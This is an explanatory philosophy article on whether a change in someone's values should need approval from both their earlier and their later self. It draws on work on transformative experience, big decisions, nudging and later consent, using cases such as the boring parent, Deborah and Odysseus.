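# Two-sided endorsement tests for value change: requiring approval from both the prior and the changed self

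## What is a two-sided endorsement test?

A two-sided endorsement test accepts a change in a person's values only if the person endorses it both from the outlook they had before the change and from the outlook they have afterwards. Take someone without children who is deciding whether to adopt, a case that Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, calls Happy Parent. This person prefers the child-free life because it leaves time for friends and volunteering and money for good causes. But they have talked to enough parents to know that adopting would probably create a bond with the child so strong that their preference would reverse. They would endorse this change only afterwards, so it fails the test.

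The name is descriptive, and the test has no single author. Versions of it appear in the philosophy of choice, where Edna Ullmann-Margalit and L. A. Paul wrote about decisions that transform the person who makes them. Others appear in the debate over nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any option, and in work on AI systems that may change what their users want. Some authors defend a version, while others, such as Pettigrew, state one in order to fix it.

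### Values and selves

Here, a value is something a person treats as worth having, doing or protecting, and gives weight to when choosing. It is steadier than a passing want. A value change is a shift in those weights. The person may drop one value for another, acquire a value where they had none, or come to understand an old one differently. Learning a new fact is not by itself a value change. A commuter who takes the train because the road is closed still cares about getting to work.

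Endorsing something means approving of it on reflection, not just enjoying it or going along with it. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes a hypothetical smoker, Ted, who wishes he had never started but cannot quit. Ted goes along with his habit every day but does not endorse it.

The prior self is the person before the change, and the changed self is the same person after it, each judging by the values they hold at the time. The word "self" need not mean more than the "evaluative outlook" that someone holds at a given time, a phrase Burri (2022) uses in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*.

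Some philosophers mean more by a "changed self" than a person whose values have changed. Ullmann-Margalit thought that the biggest decisions turn us into a different person. In an example from Derek Parfit, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune tells his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if he ever loses his ideals. Pettigrew, in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), treats a person as a collective of earlier and later selves. The encyclopedia also describes Chan's view that the person before and the person after may be the same being with different "practical identities", meaning different core preferences and life goals. A two-sided test can be used without settling this dispute, because it requires two judgements, one from each set of values, and both sets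 belong to what everyone would ordinarily call one person.

### Self-ratification

A value change tends to produce a self who approves of it, whatever its merits. This tendency, called self-ratification, is a weakness of the later judgement, which may otherwise seem the more trustworthy of the two because by then the person knows what the new life is like.

Sunstein's clearest examples are Mary and Thomas. Mary would prefer whichever health insurance plan she was started on, whether a cheap one with thin coverage or an expensive one with generous coverage. Thomas is seriously ill and unsure about an operation. He will have it if his doctor stresses what he stands to lose by refusing, and decline if the doctor stresses what he stands to lose by having it. Both will think themselves better off whichever way they are pushed, so we cannot tell from their contentment which push was right.

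Sunstein raises these cases as a difficulty for the "as judged by themselves" standard, which he proposed with the economist Richard Thaler. Under this standard, a nudge is justified if the people it steers would judge themselves better off. Mary and Thomas had no firm preference to begin with, but the difficulty does not depend on that. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) find the same difficulty in life-changing decisions, where people might be happy whichever option they choose.

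Later approval is evidence that a change was for the better only to the extent that approval is more likely after a good change than after a bad one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 per cent of people approve after a change for the better and 90 per cent approve after a change for the worse. An observer who starts at even odds and learns that the changed self approves should move from 50 per cent to about 51. If the changed self disapproves, the observer should move much further, down to 33 per cent, because disapproval is twice as common after a bad change. So self-ratification can make later approval almost uninformative while later regret remains informative. Sunstein makes a related point about Gretchen, who enjoyed high-calorie lunches until her employer rearranged the cafeteria, and who now enjoys salad. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the standard.

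The tendency arises mainly because the person judges the new values by those same values. Psychological effects also contribute. In a standard experiment, people rate some items, choose between two that they like about equally, and then rate them again. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled versions of this experiment that exclude a known statistical artefact, and concluded that choosing alters what people prefer. People also tend to believe that they have improved over the years. The most widely accepted explanation, according to *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, is that they rate their past selves lower to protect their present self-regard.

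Sunstein recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. Yet a change that leads people to approve of it is not necessarily bad. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, observes that cults and brainwashing produce such approval, but so does ordinary child-rearing, in which parents restrict their children and also instil the values by which the children later approve of the restrictions.

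### The four possible results

Each self may endorse a change or not, which gives four combinations.

| Who endorses the change | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Both selves | Ted sees graphic warnings on cigarette packets, quits, and is glad | Agreed: passes |
| Only the prior self | A casual runner joins a racing club in order to care more about winning. She comes to care, and wishes that she did not | **Disputed** |
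| Only the changed self | The would-be parent adopts, and would not now go back | **Disputed** |
| Neither self | A soldier comes home from war with a bleaker outlook, which he did not want before and does not want now | Agreed: fails |

The last column compares the two-sided test with two one-sided tests, which require approval from only the prior self or only the changed self. The tests' results match for Ted and for the soldier but differ in the middle rows. The prior-self test accepts the runner's change and rejects the parent's, the changed-self test does the reverse, and the two-sided test rejects both.

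Intuitions about the mixed cells do not neatly match the pattern of approval. Sunstein's Jonathan likes to talk on the phone while driving, stops after vivid warnings, and now cannot imagine why anyone would do it. He belongs in the same row as the parent, but few people would complain on his behalf. Pettigrew notes that a government that nudged people into adopting children, on the ground that they would be glad later, seems at first sight to have overstepped.

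The table classifies changes in values, which are easy to confuse with actions. Burri discusses an example of Pettigrew's in which Fernando can sign an irrevocable pledge to give a tenth of his pension payments to charity. He wants to sign, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. His prior self endorses the pledge and his changed self does not. For the change in his values, the positions are presumably reversed, with the younger Fernando sorry that it is coming and the retired Fernando content with it.

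### Necessary, sufficient, or only evidence

People who say that both selves should approve a value change may be making any of three claims. One is that double approval is necessary, so no change is acceptable without it. Another is that it is sufficient, so any change that both selves approve is acceptable. The most modest is that double approval is evidence that the change is probably an improvement.

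A single acceptable change that one of the selves rejects would refute the claim that approval from both is necessary for a change to be acceptable, but not the claim that it is sufficient. A single unacceptable change that both selves approve would refute only the sufficiency claim. Neither case would refute the evidential claim, which concerns how often approval and improvement go together, because approval can be evidence of improvement despite some exceptions. The evidential claim is also about improvement rather than acceptability. A change is acceptable if it may properly come about, and an improvement if it leaves the person better off or with better values. Someone who comes to prefer jazz to folk music has undergone an acceptable change, but probably not an improvement.

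Writers on paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good, divide along similar lines even when they are not discussing approval from both sides. *Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) proposes a condition based on consent that is meant to be both necessary and sufficient for justified interference. C. L. Ten, in a passage in The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, denies that later consent is necessary when the person's judgement was impaired at the time. If we pull someone back from an unsafe bridge, our interference is not wrong just because he condemns it afterwards. Sunstein takes welfare as the goal and treats people's own judgements as good but imperfect evidence of whether a nudge has promoted it. Pettigrew's first statement of the before-and-after rule treats approval as both sufficient and necessary. A nudge is legitimate if people would be happy with it both before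 and after, and illegitimate if they would have refused it beforehand.

### What each version has to settle

Two authors can agree on all this and still have different tests in mind, because "approves" leaves a good deal open.

Approval may be actual or hypothetical. Nobody can consult the changed self before the change happens, and some people die before anyone can ask them. Pettigrew's version avoids this problem by using hypothetical approval, meaning what the person would say with ample time, all the relevant evidence and no errors of reasoning. But then someone has to decide what counts as an error. Suppose a nudge raises a worker's pension contribution from £140 to £200 a month. A worker who gives little weight to the distant future may object. Whether the idealised worker would also object depends on whether such steep discounting is an error or a legitimate attitude, and theorists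 of rational choice disagree about that. Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, also concedes that irrelevant accidents could affect what a person would have said in a hypothetical test.

A test may require approval of the result of a change or of the process that led to it. In Christman's example, a pupil loves being able to play the piano but hates the techniques of the crotchety old teacher who made it possible. The changed self's approval would satisfy a test of results but not a test of process. Pettigrew makes the same distinction for nudges. People who want to direct their own lives, mistakes included, may be glad of the choice they made without being glad that a nudge led them to it. In one of Chwang's cases, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither he nor the owner knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled inside. The owner can be pleased with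 the outcome and still demand payment for the bag.

The test must also specify when to seek the changed self's approval. Chwang considers an objection from the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff, who points out that a person may become grateful for an interference and later regret it. A new parent might judge the change differently in the first sleepless month than ten years later.

A self that is indifferent to a change does not strictly endorse it, but some related accounts require less than endorsement. Christman's theory of autonomy, as quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), requires only that the person did not resist the development of a desire, or would not have resisted had they attended to it, provided that they were reflecting rationally and without self-deception. Chwang holds that consent, before or after the fact, means not minding. When a graduate student cited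 one of Chwang's drafts and asked permission afterwards, Chwang had no desire for it to be cited but did not mind, and counts this as consent. Gerald Dworkin, who first suggested that later consent might justify parents' restrictions, looked instead to what the child will come to welcome. A test that requires both selves to welcome a change will accept far fewer changes than one that requires only that neither object.

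Chwang notes that having no attitude is also different from not minding. Mary had no opinion about health plans before the default gave her one, and a small child has none about the values its parents are about to instil. Dementia may weaken people's connection to what used to matter to them, a problem Franklin-Hall (2024) discusses in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, and the changed self may no longer be capable of reflective approval. In such cases one of the two answers is missing, and a version of the test has to specify whether a missing answer counts as a refusal or puts the case outside the test.

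## Why do conversion-like decisions leave neither self with the last word?

Theories of rational choice usually assume that a person's values stay the same while they choose. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (2021) gives the example of planning the week's groceries. Shoppers know what they like and roughly what it costs, so they can weigh the options and choose the best one. But some decisions change the values a person would use to weigh the options, and then it is unclear whether the old or the new values should determine the choice.

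The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit analysed decisions of this kind in *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, and again in *Big Decisions* (2006). She compared decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones.

### Opting, converting and drifting

Her scale starts with small choices, such as taking one sweet from a bowl of identical ones. Nobody has a reason to prefer any particular sweet, so people just pick. The scale ends with the big personal decisions she calls opting, which have four distinguishing features.

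Someone who opts, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, makes a choice that abruptly transforms their core, meaning their beliefs and values taken together. This differs from the gradual change everyone goes through, and from a death in the family, which may transform someone just as thoroughly but isn't a decision. The choice is also irrevocable. An emigrant can perhaps buy a ticket home, but may no longer have the outlook of the person who left. Ullmann-Margalit compares wishing to be back in one's former state to wishing to be a Rothschild.

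The third mark is awareness. People who opt believe that they have a real choice between at least two viable options and that the choice will change them for good. Finally, the rejected option casts a shadow. We could tell a person's life story without mentioning what they turned down in an ordinary choice, but not what they turned down in opting, because they may go on measuring the worth of their life against it. Her examples include King Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved, and people who defected from the Eastern bloc to the West.

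Ullmann-Margalit offers these examples tentatively, because an onlooker cannot easily tell opting from converting. Converts also change their lives knowingly and more or less irreversibly, but they feel compelled and do not believe they have a choice. They look back on their former life as wrong or wicked. She suspects that Tolstoy, who went to live as a peasant among peasants, was a convert in this sense, and so were the Apostles. Gustav Mahler probably was not, because he became a Christian to remove an obstacle to his career. Conversion does not have to involve religion. *Big Decisions* mentions people who converted to communism, and others who converted away from it.

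People who drift know they are making decisions but do not realise the decisions are big. Each step towards a marriage, a career or a drug addiction may look minor at the time, and the person can see only in retrospect that the steps settled the course of their life.

These differences affect how a two-sided test would work. Someone who opts knows what is at stake and can say beforehand whether they approve, but someone who drifts never faces the question, so there may be no prior judgement to consult. A convert's later approval is especially weak evidence that the change was good, because condemning the old life is part of having converted. Later approval from someone who opted is stronger evidence, because they still take the rejected life seriously as an alternative.

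### The boring parent

In a note to *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit retells a story about a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had turned into the "boring type" once they became parents, and he did not want to be like them. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had foreseen, and was happy.

Ullmann-Margalit thinks we can make sense of this story only by considering second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. A change from liking late nights out to liking quiet evenings discussing schools would, by itself, be no more puzzling than losing one's taste for loud music. But beforehand the man also preferred not to have the preferences of the father he would become, and afterwards he seems to have approved of having them.

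Like the change in the Happy Parent case, this one fails a two-sided test. Yet the man chose to have the child, presumably because he wanted one enough to put up with becoming boring. He would then have accepted the change in his values as an unwelcome side effect. Many people probably make big decisions this way. A test that counts reluctant acceptance as refusal will reject changes that people freely and knowingly brought on themselves.

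Ullmann-Margalit responds to the question of whether he opted rightly by asking who is asking, who is answering, "and on whose behalf?" While he is still hesitating, the man wants advice, which he can assess only by the values he already has. Once he is a father, he wants to appraise what he did, and he will use the values he has by then. A friend might ask on behalf of either self, or of the whole life that includes both. The right answer could be different in each case.

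She poses the problem that a two-sided test addresses, but she does not propose such a test. In *Opting* she argues only that the usual notion of optimal choice does not apply to these decisions, and that this does not make the people who take them mad. She recommends small, reversible steps where these are possible, but otherwise leaves open how people could opt reasonably.

### Two arguments that reasons run out

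Her first argument concerns a woman who chooses as carefully as anyone could. She gathers all the relevant evidence, including evidence about how she would feel later, and takes the option that best satisfies her desires given her beliefs. But the choice then changes her beliefs and desires, which together make up what Ullmann-Margalit calls her "rationality base". Her careful choice may look foolish when judged from the new base.

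Some invented figures show the difficulty. Before he has a child, the hesitant man rates the child-free life at 8 out of 10 and life as a boring father at 4. As a father, he would rate them at 3 and 9. Decision theory gives a clear recommendation for either pair of ratings, but no rule for choosing between the pairs.

Ordinary changes of taste create a milder version of this problem. In an example from Oxford University Press's blog, someone who loves Disney World can buy a year's pass that becomes valid when they turn 80. If they consult only their present tastes, they will pay too much. But their tastes will probably fade whether or not they buy the pass, whereas the hesitant man's choice determines which tastes he will later use to judge that choice.

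A person might try to predict the change and allow for it. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit grants that when someone revises a few probabilities or values, theorists can often calculate how the revision will spread to the rest. But she thinks that opting changes how the person organises experience, much as someone looking at a drawing of a duck may suddenly see a rabbit, and that the person cannot work out the new arrangement from the old one. The boring parent is an awkward case for this psychological claim, because he predicted his new preferences accurately but could not decide how much weight they deserved.

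Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, takes the argument to raise a doubt about whether the person before the choice is the same person as the one after it. Ullmann-Margalit seems to mean something weaker, since she says in her notes that she is concerned with "personality identity", which she contrasts with personal identity. The weaker reading is enough for her purpose, because one person's standards can conflict over time.

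The argument has force only where the two sets of preferences conflict. If both favour the same choice, it does not matter which we consult, and a two-sided test relies on this agreement. According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), the philosopher Marcus Arvan recommends acting on principles that one's present self and all of one's possible future selves could rationally endorse together, and argues that only moral principles of fairness qualify. His proposal concerns how to act rather than which value changes to accept, but he too looks for common ground between selves. Sunstein, in *Deciding to Opt* (2023), would rather set the competing preferences aside and find out which choice would make the person's life better. That requires an account of what makes a life good, and the two selves may disagree about that too.

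The second argument, which appears in *Big Decisions* but not in the earlier essay, is that reasons always belong to some framework of standards, so nobody can give reasons for adopting the framework itself. For example, we cannot justify deduction without using it, and we cannot use moral reasons to justify choosing to be moral. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that people make their most fundamental choices "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons". If she is right, a two-sided test combines two verdicts that ultimately no reasons support.

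This conclusion probably does not apply to most big decisions, however. It concerns the basic canons of morality, logic and rationality, which she had said in *Opting* need not change when someone opts. A new father, for example, reasons by the same logic as before, and he probably still thinks that he should keep his promises and treat people fairly, as his younger self did. These shared standards may not settle whether he should have had a child, but they give both selves some reasons in common.

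### Criticising values from within

Ben-Menahem agrees that people often make their biggest decisions without adequate reasons, but she denies that they have to. In her view, the framework argument depends on a mistaken comparison between a person's values and the axioms of a deductive system. In geometry, we derive theorems from axioms that we cannot prove within the same system. But nobody's values are organized so neatly. We cannot list them all or say exactly where one ends and another begins, and we are often wrong about which are fundamental.

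She finds a better model in science, where researchers test a theory by its consequences and amend or replace it if it keeps failing. People who lose faith in communism, or in life on a kibbutz, usually notice results they cannot accept before they question the foundations that led to them. Calling a result unacceptable is itself a value judgement, but they can make it using values they already hold. They don't need a push from outside either. Mathematicians doubted Euclid's parallel postulate for centuries, and their own attempts to resolve those doubts led to non-Euclidean geometry.

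This is a convincing reply to the framework argument. A communist who cares about the freedom of workers and learns about forced labour camps has a reason, by communist standards, to reconsider. Such a person might even approve, in advance, of losing their faith if communism turned out to lead to such camps. Here the prior self can have good reasons to endorse a deep change.

The reply is less effective against the argument from discontinuity. The hesitant man did not deplore the results of his child-free life, nor, as far as we know, did the father deplore the results of his. Both outlooks survive criticism from within, so such criticism cannot show which should prevail. The disillusioned communist has also seen the results, whereas someone deciding whether to have a first child has seen only how it turned out for other people.

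Ben-Menahem's second suggestion does bear on discontinuity. Drawing on the philosopher Hili Razinsky's work on ambivalence, she argues that people ordinarily doubt some of their beliefs and are drawn to more than one way of life. A radical change may therefore grow out of attractions they already had. The hesitant man fits this description, because someone with no wish for children would not have hesitated. His prior self was divided, so a test that requires a single answer from him has to specify how to count a divided self.

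Some changes, however, may be out of reach of criticism from within. In *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, Faulkner (2019) uses "conversion" more broadly than Ullmann-Margalit and holds that every conversion is "prospectively unintelligible", meaning that the new outlook leads to some judgement that the person could neither see to be true nor reason their way to from the old one. One of his examples comes from Jonathan Lear's book about the Crow, a Native American people. For Crow warriors, courage meant acts such as planting a stick in the ground in battle and refusing to retreat from it. Such acts lost their meaning once the Crow moved to a reservation. Their chief, Plenty Coups, came to think that courage lay in listening and learning what the Crow had to do to keep their lands. On Faulkner's account, a young warrior could have understood these words but could not have seen why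 anyone would believe them. Through criticism from within, he might have seen that the old ideal was failing, but not what should replace it.

But the Crow already believed that dreams revealed the order of the universe, and Plenty Coups took his new ideal from a dream about the chickadee, a bird that learns from others. Their old outlook therefore let them trust the source of the new ideal before they fully grasped its merits. Prior approval may often rest more on trust than on understanding.

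### What the prior self cannot know

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that in many big decisions the prior self cannot fully understand what it is asked to approve. Ullmann-Margalit had already remarked that people who opt cannot tell what their new outlook will feel like, but Paul explains why and makes this ignorance central to her argument.

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), Paul defines a transformative experience as one that changes a person in two connected ways. It is epistemically transformative, meaning that they learn what something is like and could not have learned it otherwise. It is also personally transformative, meaning that some of their core preferences change. The first change often leads to the second. For example, when new parents discover what it is like to love their child, they can imagine and evaluate possibilities that they could not properly imagine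 before, and their priorities shift as a result. Descriptions are no substitute for the experience. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul considers a man blind from birth who is thinking about an operation. We could tell him that green will be his favourite colour, but he still would not know what it is like to see green.

Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted it say they love their new lives and that you have to become a vampire to understand why. Paul replies that their testimony shows only that vampires are happy to be vampires. She compares it to hearing that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy is content, which would be no reason to have one. So the prior self cannot see the merits of the new life directly, and cannot simply rely on the approval of people who have already changed.

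Paul is less pessimistic than Ullmann-Margalit about rationality in the narrow sense. According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, Paul accepts that someone could use statistics about other people's satisfaction to make a rational choice. But in her view, they cannot choose rationally while also meeting the requirement she calls authenticity, which is to rely on their own understanding of what each life would be like.

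Critics say that Paul exaggerates our ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Elizabeth Harman's point that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some idea of what parenthood is like. Others mention babysitting, or the sleepless nights that graduate students already know. Paul answers that if such a person knows enough, then parenthood will not be transformative for them. This protects her definition but leaves open how many prospective parents are as ignorant as her argument assumes. Partial knowledge of what the new life is like may be enough for a sensible judgement.

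Other critics argue that we can know an experience is good without knowing what it is like. In one thought experiment, everyone who looks into a mystery box has a positive experience that they cannot describe. Looking seems rational, but the example works because we assume that people's standards stay the same when they look. If the box also changed what they counted as positive, their reports would raise the same doubt as the vampires'.

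Sarah Moss has pointed out a further weakness of statistics. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who has not decided about the epidural does not know that her chance is one half. Prospective parents may likewise be unable to tell which parents they resemble in the ways that matter.

How much this ignorance matters depends on what people base their decisions on. A study by Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli, mentioned in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, found that how an outcome will feel plays only a minor role in people's decisions. Someone who has a child because they value family life may not need to know how parenthood will feel.

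### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul's own answer is that people can base the decision on whether they want to discover who they would become, so they do not have to claim to know how the two lives would feel. Someone who wants to find out already has a reason to go ahead, while someone who would rather remain as they are can decline, even if others assure them that they would be happier as a parent.

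The most obvious objection to choosing for the sake of discovery is that a child or a spouse deserves more consideration than curiosity provides. Someone choosing between two transformative options, such as the army and medical school, would also discover something either way, so the wish for discovery does not favour one over the other. Agnes Callard, who presses this point, thinks that people can instead act on a partial grasp of the value they hope to acquire. Another objection, reported in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, is that people who choose this way cannot know whether they will become someone who regrets the choice.

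The main question for a two-sided test is what the prior self has approved. People who choose discovery approve of finding out who they will become, but this does not amount to approving the values they end up with, because they do not yet know what those values are. A woman who becomes a devoted mother and one who comes to resent her child could have given the same approval for the same reason before the birth.

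The prior self's half of the test can be strict or lenient, and both versions have a drawback. A strict version requires the prior self to understand what it is like to live by the new values before approving them. If Paul is right, nobody can do this before a transformative experience, so every such change fails, however good it is. A lenient version accepts approval based on statistics, trust or the wish for discovery. The prior self can give this approval, but it is weaker evidence that the change will be for the better.

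The prior self needs less knowledge to refuse a change than to approve it. A woman who declines to become a parent because she loves her present life does not need to know what parenthood is like. Her refusal is weak evidence of whether she would be better off as a mother, so treating it as a forecast gives it too much weight. It may still deserve respect as a decision about her own life. Even perfect foresight would not always change such a refusal. The boring parent correctly foresaw what would happen to him and still disapproved of it.

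## Why not simply ask the later self, or the earlier one?

Requiring approval from only one self would be simpler than a two-sided test, and people often reason as if one were enough. Parents who tell a child she will be glad of her piano lessons one day are deferring to her later self, while someone who gives a friend the car keys before a party and tells the friend not to give them back is deferring to the earlier one.

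### What the later self knows

The changed self has lived the new life, which the prior self could only guess at, and has to go on living it. Experience also mattered to John Stuart Mill, who usually trusted people to judge their own interests but made an exception for irrevocable decisions. In a passage quoted in Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972), he argues that we should presume in favour of people's judgement when it rests on actual experience, but not when they formed it beforehand and cannot reverse it "even after experience has condemned it".

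This knowledge covers only the path taken, though. Sebo and Paul, in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, point out that people who have taken one path cannot accurately value the others. A mother knows what motherhood is like, but not what her child-free middle age would have been like. People may also remember the past as better than it was. Chwang discusses Peter Gardner's warning that adults see their schooldays through rose-tinted spectacles, and replies that people can idealize the future too. That seems right, so nostalgia is no reason to prefer the earlier self.

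### Why Deborah should wait

*"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) examines the inference from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it". One evening Harman was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a movie, and realised she would be glad the next day if she worked. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to the alternative, not feeling cheerful. She thinks her reasoning was good because working was the better option, which explained both why she should work and why she would be glad.

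Pettigrew retells one of her cases to show how the same inference can fail. Deborah has decided to have a baby and can try to conceive now or in three months. She currently has a virus, and a child conceived while she has it will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits, the virus and the risk will be gone. She would much rather have a child who doesn't face this. But if she conceives now, she will probably love her child so much that she prefers having this child, despite the prognosis, to having any other. Waiting would produce a different child, from a different egg and sperm. So Deborah will be glad if she conceives now, but she should obviously wait.

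In Harman's version of the case, a girl conceives at fourteen. Years later, she may recognise that things would have gone much better if she had waited, and still prefer that her child exists. Harman considers this preference reasonable and denies that love has clouded the mother's judgement, since the mother has not misunderstood anything.

Another explanation is that Deborah would be glad either way, since she would also love the child she had later. This shows that the inference is unreliable, because it would support both conceiving now and waiting. But people who expect to be happy with either of two options usually conclude that both are reasonable, so this does not explain why conceiving now is unreasonable. Comparing how glad she would be in each case does not help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. She would be more intensely glad to have a fifth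 child than to have prudently stopped at four, even though a fifth would leave her and the other children considerably worse off.

Harman's own explanation is that a preference can be reasonable later without being reasonable now. She considers a principle, which she calls Reflection for Desires, that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference in the future, and will be no worse placed to judge then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible. If a doctor knows that tomorrow's better evidence will convince her that a patient has measles, she should believe it today. Beliefs are meant to be true, and the truth about the patient will be the same tomorrow. But what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love, and that changes. Deborah's later preference will rest on her love for a particular child. That child doesn't exist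 yet, and she is choosing between two prospects, one much worse than the other. Her future gladness therefore gives her no reason to conceive now.

Harman still counts gladness as evidence in ordinary cases, but she lists several things that defeat it. The gladness might be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence. It might arise from love for someone, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Her example of joining the Army Reserves is closer to a change in values than Deborah's is. The recruit likes challenging authority and does not mind being lazy, but knows that the army would instil toughness and respect for authority, and that they would come to value both. Harman thinks this prediction is a bad reason to enlist, though she admits it may seem a good one.

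Her argument is weaker here because her clearest counterexamples involve love for a particular person, and the recruit's later approval does not. She answers that once the general principle has failed, nobody has a reason to believe a version restricted to other cases. That removes the principle's support, but it does not show that the recruit's later approval is worthless as evidence. If most former recruits were glad they had joined, someone deciding whether to join might reasonably give that some weight.

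People can consult others who have already made the choice, but the same problem affects their testimony. Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that a woman could rationally rely on testimony about the value of pregnancy and parenthood. She also discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they will be thinking about how glad they are that their own children exist.

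Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, finds a problem even in the ordinary cases. If the alternative to working on the paper is an evening with an old friend, the writer may be glad whichever she chooses, so her gladness about the paper does not show that working was better. Howard recommends predicting people's attitudes under every option. Howard describes an old French circus clown who fondly recalled that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown's approval seems sincere, but it hardly justifies what his father did. With sound legs, he would presumably not have wished them broken, so comparing the two futures counts against the father's choice. For Deborah the two futures tie, so she has to decide on other grounds, such as the cancer.

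### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" standard relies on people's judgement after a nudge. Pettigrew observes that this is essentially Harman's inference in the third person. Paul and Sunstein connect the standard to the liberal political tradition because it gives authority to people's own judgements, and people may be uniquely well placed to know whether a choice has made them better off.

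The standard suits cases in which people's aims stay the same. For example, a library café might list the healthy dishes first because customers tend to choose whatever they see first. This helps a customer who already wants a long and healthy life to pursue her own aim. Pettigrew calls this means paternalism, and contrasts it with ends paternalism, which steers people towards aims that the government thinks better than theirs. A nudge towards adoption blurs the distinction because it steers a contentedly child-free person towards an end they do not have, but has given them that end by the time anyone applies the standard. The standard would also allow a government to nudge Deborah into conceiving now.

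Paul and Sunstein conclude that the standard is indeterminate, rather than wrong, for transformative choices. If people would be happy with either choice, the standard permits a nudge towards parenthood and a nudge away from it, and a government could cite it to support whichever it already favoured. There may be more than two possible verdicts. Sebo and Paul describe someone who wants one child, but would come to prefer none if they stayed childless, and might come to prefer twins if they had twins.

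Paul and Sunstein suggest that how well people's lives actually go might settle such cases, much as Sunstein proposed for big decisions, but they acknowledge serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared on a single scale. Even if the lives can be compared, this solution loses part of the standard's appeal, because the people concerned no longer have the final word on whether they are better off.

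The later self may also approve because the earlier self made the sacrifice. Pettigrew notes that if only a retired person's opinion counted, it would always be legitimate to nudge workers into sacrifices that benefit them in old age. The pensioner enjoys money that the younger worker had to go without. In this case the later self's approval may reflect their position in time more than anything they have learned.

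### Consent that the intervention produced

Philosophers debating paternalism faced a version of this problem decades earlier. Dworkin described parents' restrictions as a "wager" that the child will later recognise their wisdom. He meant this to limit parental power as well as excuse it. In outline, Carter's consent condition accepts consent given either before or after the interference, whereas a two-sided test requires both.

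Any theory that justifies an intervention by later consent has to deal with interventions that produce that consent. Howard discusses an example from John Rawls in which a psychiatrist considers a treatment, such as shock therapy, that would make a patient abandon one philosophical belief for another. Afterwards the patient would approve of both the new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist can defend the treatment by saying that she will be glad of it, but the only reason he can give for her being glad is that he will have treated her. The natural remedy is to count later consent only if the intervention did not produce it.

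But "manufacture" must mean more than "cause", since all our values have causes. Piano lessons, for example, cause the love of music that later leads a pupil to approve of them. Howard therefore thinks Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly. Approval that the treatment implanted directly justifies nothing. If the patient has developed new values over time and can defend them with independent reasons, however, her approval may deserve some weight even though the treatment started the process.

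Chwang similarly distinguishes brainwashing, which bypasses a person's reasoning, from pulling a man back from an unsafe bridge, which leaves him able to think for himself about whether he minds. Chwang does not say exactly which ways of causing consent are legitimate, but he shows that earlier consent must also be caused legitimately. If a surgeon brainwashes someone today into agreeing to an operation tomorrow, the agreement is worthless even though it was given before the operation.

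The condition excludes Rawls's psychiatrist, but it is less helpful with the clown. Howard suspects that the clown's approval may be an adaptive preference, the philosopher Jon Elster's term for a preference that people unconsciously adjust to fit the few options they have left. An observer may be unable to tell whether the clown truly loves his profession or persuaded himself to love it because his injuries ruled out so much else.

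Deborah is an even harder case. Nobody has tampered with her mind, and she can explain clearly why she prefers the child she has. Her approval would satisfy any sensible condition against manufactured consent, but it still would not justify conceiving now. A test that relies only on the later self's approval therefore needs more than a rule against brainwashing.

### The earlier self's authority

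Before a change, only the prior self can decide, and the life in question is theirs. Mill defended this kind of authority in a passage that Dworkin quotes, saying that a person's way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is best in itself. On this view, people are entitled to refuse new values even if they would be happier with them.

Asking the prior self also protects people from being remade, because a change cannot produce approval that was given before it began. Rawls's patient would presumably have refused the treatment, and Deborah already prefers to wait. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who knew that the Sirens' song would enchant him, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later command to release him. Dworkin thinks the crew may disregard his change of mind, since he gave the order to guard against it.

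Sebo and Paul give the less exotic case of a graduate considering a career in finance to give the money away. The graduate fears that the job will weaken this commitment, and cannot tell whether a later change of mind would be a rational response to new arguments or a rationalisation of self-interest. Someone who now cares about giving has little reason to be reassured that they would later be content to keep the money.

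But the Odysseus example makes the earlier self's authority look stronger than it is. The Sirens' spell wears off, and once the ship has passed them he will presumably be glad that his crew refused to untie him. His earlier and later selves agree, and only the enchanted self in between objects. If a person's values change permanently, the earlier self's orders are harder to defend.

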